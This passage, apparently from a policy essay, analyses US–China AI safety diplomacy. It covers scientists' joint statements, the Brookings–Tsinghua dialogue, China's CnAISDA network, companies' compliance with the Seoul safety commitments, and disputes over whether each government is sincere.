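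An IDAIS statement can still show that the fear is not only American or Western, because some of China's most respected scientists sign it. Their signatures matter to officials deciding whether the subject is respectable.

*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* warns that, because of China's political system, people's published views are not straightforward evidence of what they think. A scientist might keep quiet about a worry that embarrasses Chinese companies, or overstate one by repeating an official slogan without much conviction. In July 2024, Andrew Yao told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". That is hard to explain as a slogan, because it was much stronger than the language Chinese officials were using.

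The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue is more informative in one respect, because its members disagree about where AI is heading. At Brookings' January 2025 webinar, Ryan Hass said the Chinese participants had seemed more sceptical than the Americans that AGI would arrive soon, or at all. Lu Chuanying said he didn't believe the current technical path would lead to AGI. Dong Ting suggested several reasons for the difference, including the pressure on Chinese start-ups to make money quickly. Xiao added that Chinese experts argue fiercely about AGI among themselves.

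Participants who expected different futures nevertheless agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement is better evidence that a proposal could win wide support than agreement between people who share a fear. But the organisers chose participants who were willing to talk to the other country, and many officials are not.

The experts who sign statements also have limited influence on policymakers. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* says American researchers in track two dialogues and the specialists who brief Congress work in "largely separate professional worlds". In May 2026 Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that American policymakers gave "almost no support" to formal talks with China on governing AI. Politicians who don't want to discuss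 the threat with Beijing may still agree with the scientists about it. Wasil and Durgin quote a 2024 proposal by four senators, Romney, Reed, Moran and King, which warned that AI could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

Chinese scholars may have better access to their government. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) uses interviews and Chinese documents to study CnAISDA, the network that represents China in talks with other countries' AI safety institutes. Academics are one of the main routes by which policy ideas reach Chinese leaders, and Xue Lan, who has signed IDAIS statements, advises the State Council. But the study describes CnAISDA's group as a minority in a policy community focused mostly on development and competitiveness, so leaders may hear its arguments without acting on them.

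Kimmel suggests that Washington ask outside experts for public comments before the talks, as it did for a new US-China trade board after the May summit. This would take little effort, and officials would learn which safety work needs the other government's involvement.

### When the same words cover different aims

Officials and scientists in both countries may endorse the same sentence but want different things from it. Kimmel notes that one government may use "safety" or "controllability" to mean protecting users, while the other may use it to mean protecting its own technology industry from foreign threats.

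A 2015 agreement between Obama and Xi shows how this can go wrong. They promised that neither government would knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets if the intent was to give companies a competitive advantage. Suppose a Chinese intelligence service stole the design of an American jet engine. Beijing could say the purpose was to assess a military threat, Washington could say it was to help a Chinese manufacturer, and the text would not settle the dispute. Kimmel calls the promise short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusted the other to judge intent.

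The English and Chinese versions of a document can differ. CnAISDA's launch document, which Singer and colleagues reprint in both languages, appeared in Paris in February 2025. The English version calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might cause a catastrophe. The Chinese version calls for early warning about such systems but does not mention thresholds. To set a threshold, people must choose a measurable point at which they will react. Without one, they can wait until somebody feels alarmed. In the organisation's name, "safety" comes before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues think this may be a way to stress safety abroad and development at home.

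### The dispute over sincerity

Some Americans suspect that Beijing talks about AI safety to gain time or advanced chips. Kimmel summarises their argument that China has little reason to give anything up in direct talks, and that long negotiations delay changes it doesn't want. The Los Angeles Times describes a related pattern in which Beijing gets concessions by saying it is behind. Kimmel adds that either government might want talks that achieve nothing, to look responsible or to put off binding rules.

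The case of CnAISDA gives these critics some support. Singer and colleagues found that it had no staff or budget of its own and that its website was only in English. It mainly represented China abroad, and they think the government backed it largely to get a place in global discussions. They also believe that its leading members are genuinely worried, which is compatible with the government having other motives.

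At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, leading developers promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds that would trigger action. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit, and 01.AI and MiniMax signed later. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a similar domestic pledge. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, written in 2025 by the three researchers who studied CnAISDA, says that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. The domestic pledge was renewed in summer 2025 without DeepSeek, which had signed the first version.

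This is fairly strong evidence that the promises had not yet changed what Chinese companies did. It is weaker evidence that Beijing is insincere. Compliance with the Seoul commitments was patchy worldwide, and several American companies have since weakened their own pledges, so a fair test of Chinese sincerity has to use a standard that American companies could pass.

More recent figures are mixed. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) cites Concordia AI's finding that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety test results with any release in the past year. Chinese researchers' monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. Test reporting is the better measure of how well the public is protected, because it shows whether companies apply safety work to their products, while the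 growth in papers shows that researchers have time and money for the subject.

Shanghai AI Laboratory's published framework and tests are harder to dismiss as diplomacy. According to AI Frontiers, the laboratory used testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute and studied risks that Chinese evaluators had mostly neglected. The commerce ministry's draft export rule would also burden Chinese companies, and a government interested only in its image abroad would have little reason to do that. But the rule would protect Chinese technology too, so it does not prove that the government was motivated by fear of a catastrophe.

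Kendra Schaefer of Trivium, a research firm that follows Chinese policy, thinks Americans often misread the evidence. In Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, she argues that Beijing takes the risk seriously but will not accept that China's own progress is the problem. She also expects that after a major AI accident, China might close itself off, as it did with COVID, rather than share what happened. If she is right, Beijing could be sincere about the risk and still fail to use the incident channel when it was most needed.

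The Chinese side suspects that Washington uses safety to hold China back. The Korea Times reports that Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China. In July 2026 Xi objected to countries "overstretching the national security concept" and putting one country's security above that of others.

American sanctions make this suspicion reasonable. In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of CnAISDA, on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from trading with it or transferring technology to it. The listing does not forbid ordinary conversation, but AI Frontiers notes that its limits on technical subjects are unclear and bound to discourage contact. Washington may have had good military reasons, but the listing made it riskier for Americans to approach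 one of the Chinese institutions most useful for cooperation on safety.

Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* presents a stronger version of the accusation. In it, Chinese commentators argue that Americans who want to slow AI down and those who refuse to are both trying to contain China. One of them, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, says that AI companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". He has a point about Amodei, whose proposal included tighter controls on China. But if both slowing down and refusing to slow down count as containment, hardly any American policy could be evidence against the accusation.

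It also leaves out how much of the American alarm concerns American companies. Amodei wanted outside evaluators at his own company, and the government briefly forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models. After the September summit, SCSP (2026) observed in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that neither government had agreed to slow anything. Trump had written that China shared his wish to leave AI alone. Each government may suspect the other of using safety as a competitive weapon, but neither has so far used it to secure an agreement that restrains the other's development.

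### Whether unofficial talks changed policy

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue offers the best evidence that track-two talks influence governments, and the order of events is well documented. In a Brookings article from April 2024, a month before the Geneva talks and seven months before the Lima meeting, Hass and Colin Kahl wrote that the unofficial teams had worked discreetly "in part to help lay a path" for the governments. They also reported that the two teams already agreed on human control of nuclear weapons.

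The date shows that the dialogue's leaders did not invent their agreement after Lima to take credit, but it does not show that the dialogue caused the commitment made there. The United States had made a similar commitment with Britain and France in 2022, so the American government did not need track two to persuade it. It is less clear why China agreed in 2024. The dialogue may have shown Chinese officials that the idea was safe to accept, or they may have decided for their own reasons while preparing for the summit. An account from a Chinese official who used the experts' work would help to settle this, but none seems to be public.

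The claim about Geneva is weaker. MacCarthy and Schonander say the dialogue helped lay the groundwork for that meeting but do not explain how. They also say the meeting focused on military uses of AI, whereas American participants remember arguments about runaway AI and export controls. If the unofficial teams did lay groundwork, it was for different topics from the ones discussed.

At the webinar, Xiao made more modest claims for the dialogue than Kahl did. She thought it had achieved its original aims of communication and mutual understanding, but said tensions between the countries had limited its progress. The long gap in official talks after Geneva supports her view, because the unofficial meetings continued throughout and the gap ended only after the alarm about Mythos.

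Track two talks probably have more influence on what governments say once they want to talk than on whether they talk. For example, Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, recalled that in its early years each side wrote memos explaining how it thought military AI could fail. If Americans believe Chinese engineers do not understand those failures, they may conclude that China will rush ahead and that the United States must cut corners too. The memos made that argument harder to defend, at least among the people who read them.

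The scientists' dialogues may have had more effect within China, through the IDAIS signatories who helped build CnAISDA. Its launch document calls for scientific agreement on red lines. Singer and colleagues think the CnAISDA group may have influenced an April 2025 Politburo study session, which warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for monitoring, warning and emergency response systems.

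Xi's demand that AI stay "always under human control" sounds like the scientists' statements, but there is reason to be cautious about crediting IDAIS for it. Singer and colleagues found the same idea in ethical norms that China's science ministry published in 2021, two years before IDAIS first met. Xue chaired the advisory body responsible for those norms, so any influence he had on this policy began within China's own institutions rather than through IDAIS.

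### Former officials and the case for talking

Some former American officials think this question matters less than what the United States can learn from talks. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the American embassy in Beijing, called dialogue "self-preservation from a national security standpoint" (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). She said talks would show Washington where Chinese AI was going and what had succeeded or failed. She also asked whether Americans wanted to lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

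Her argument holds even if the Chinese government is insincere, which makes it useful in Washington. It is much less useful in Beijing, where an official could quote her last remark as proof that safety talks are a way to gather intelligence. Chinese delegates would also learn about American weaknesses, so the benefit depends on which side reveals more.

American politicians do not divide neatly by party on AI talks with China. Semafor found in May 2026 that some saw value in a channel with China but were wary of trusting it, while others thought a dialogue could backfire. Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, wanted the two most powerful countries to have some basic relationship, but said he would need to see the details. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, told a panel that the American lead complicates the talks because China is close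 enough to believe it can catch up.
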